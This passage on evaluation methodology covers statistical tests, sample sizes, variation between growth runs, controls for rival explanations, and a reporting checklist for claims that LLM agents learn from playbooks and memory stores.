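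An agent may also ignore its artefacts. In Jarmak's own benchmark, an agent worked on one task for 41 turns without using the tool under test, and Jarmak removed the task from that comparison. For memory, the monograph recommends restricting the main comparison to tasks for which the store holds something relevant, and reporting the full result alongside it. For a claim about transfer, the result on all held-out tasks seems the better main result, because a playbook that rarely applies is less useful. Dropping tasks on which the agent did not open its notes can also bias the comparison, since arm C has no matching group to drop.

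### What 200 tasks can show

D and C attempt the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. Suppose their results differ on 20 per cent of the 200 tasks. For D to lead by 7 points, or 14 tasks, D must have solved 27 tasks that C failed, and C must have solved 13 that D failed. With *b* = 27, *c* = 13 and *n* = 200, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.98) / 200 = 0.031,

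or 3.1 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 13.1 points, and the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.04.

Pairing matters a lot here because some tasks are easy for both agents and others are hard for both, and comparing task by task removes that shared variation. If the tester had compared only the two averages, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the interval would include zero. The comparison between E and D can't be paired because the tasks differ. Its standard error is 4.9 points, so the 13-point difference could plausibly be anything from 3.5 to 22.5.

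The tester should calculate how many tasks are needed before starting the runs. Jarmak recommends starting from the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the true difference is 7 points, 200 tasks give only about a 60 per cent chance of a significant result, and an 80 per cent chance takes roughly 310. If a 5-point gain would justify maintaining the playbook, the tester needs roughly 620 tasks for the same 80 per cent chance. These figures assume that the two conditions give different results on 20 per cent of tasks, a share that a small pilot can estimate.

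A non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equal. *MemDelta* (2026) compared Mem0, a memory system that makes over 1,000 model calls to extract facts from a user's history, with simply storing the history and searching it. On 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7 per cent and the simple store 73.9, a difference of one question. The McNemar test gives p = 1.0, but the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −10.8 to +8.4 points, so Mem0 could be noticeably better or worse. The study does establish that Mem0 takes far more model calls to fill.

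Repeating the runs guards against luck. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, which scored tasks from 0 to 1, one configuration led by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.3 lead on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared. Jarmak treats three runs per configuration as a minimum. Running the arms over the same days also helps, because a provider may update a model during the experiment.

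### Why one playbook is one observation

The interval from 0.9 to 13.1 points applies to a single playbook. Claiming that a system learns also requires evidence that the agent would write another good one, which this interval doesn't provide. The ACE playbooks varied widely from one growth run to the next, and Pham and colleagues found similar variation with Dynamic Cheatsheet. With the small Qwen model on WebShop, one cheatsheet raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

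Suppose the tester in the example does four more growth runs and repeats C and D for each. The five differences between D and C are 7, 1, 11, −4 and 10 points, an average of 5. Treating all 1,000 paired results as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 2.2 to 7.8, which looks convincing.

That calculation is wrong because all 200 results from one growth run share a playbook, so a bad rule in it can affect every one of them. The experiment has five independent observations of the procedure, not 1,000. Their standard deviation is 6.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 6.4/√5 = 2.8. With only five observations, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from −2.9 to 12.9 points. The first playbook helped, but the procedure may not help on average. With this much variation, the experiment would need about 15 growth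 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of 5 points.

Even this interval applies only to these 200 tasks. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because all five growth runs are tested on the same sample.

Growth runs are expensive, and testers can often afford only one. With one run, a tester can still claim that this version of the playbook helps on tasks like these, but not that the method works or that one model writes better playbooks than another. The narrower claim is all a buyer needs if the system will use exactly that version and no longer update it.

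Another option is to do several smaller growth runs. Four runs on 50 tasks each cost about as much as one on 200, and they support a claim about what the agent learns from 50 tasks. They also give a rough idea of how much playbooks vary between runs, although playbooks from longer runs may vary more or less. Restarting several runs from the same half-finished playbook is cheaper still, but it doesn't show how much luck affected the first half, because all the runs share it.

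### A control for each rival explanation

The last column gives a case in which the control, or its absence, made a difference.

| Rival explanation | Control | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra computation | A fresh agent with the same total compute (B) | TroVE |
| Retries with feedback | The same attempts and feedback for the fresh agent | SKILLREVISE |
| More text in the prompt | Placebo text (C) | SkillCenter |
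| Stored answers | Held-out tasks (D against E) | SkillEvolBench |
| Easier tasks | Fresh runs on both sets of tasks | PAST-Bench |
| Selection on a noisy score | New tasks for the winning edit | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| A lucky growth run | Several growth runs | ACE playbooks |
| Leftover files | A verified reset before every trial | Anthropic's git history |

The five arms don't control for selection, so a tester who uses the held-out tasks to choose between playbook versions needs new tasks for the final score. Jarmak recommends reserving a set of tasks before development begins, opening it only at a point decided in advance, and recording each access. Once developers have changed the system in response to failures on that set, they need a new set.

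### What to report

A reader can judge the result only with a record of where the artefacts came from and what else the tester tried. The record should contain:

- **Artefacts.** The version, size and hash of each one, and who wrote and edited it. "Playbook version 9, 64 lessons, written by the tested model; a person deleted two" is enough.
- **Reset.** What the tester restored before each trial, what stayed, and how the tester checked.
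- **Tasks seen.** Which tasks the agent attempted while writing, what feedback it received, and which tasks anyone used to choose between versions.
- **Total compute.** Tokens for growth, rejected edits and testing, listed separately. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) counts tokens for both building and testing a memory. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) charges each method for the tokens it writes while reflecting and extracting skills. The tokens an agent reads belong in the total too, because a long playbook adds to every prompt.
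- **Growth runs.** How many the tester started, how they differed, and the score of each, including any that failed.
- **Edits.** How many the system tried, how many it kept, and by what rule.
- **Set-up.** The versions of the model, harness, tools and grader, the exact prompts, and the dates of the runs if the provider doesn't keep model versions fixed.
- **Results by task.** The outcome of every attempt in every arm, so that others can run the paired tests. LAGO's published totals did not allow this.
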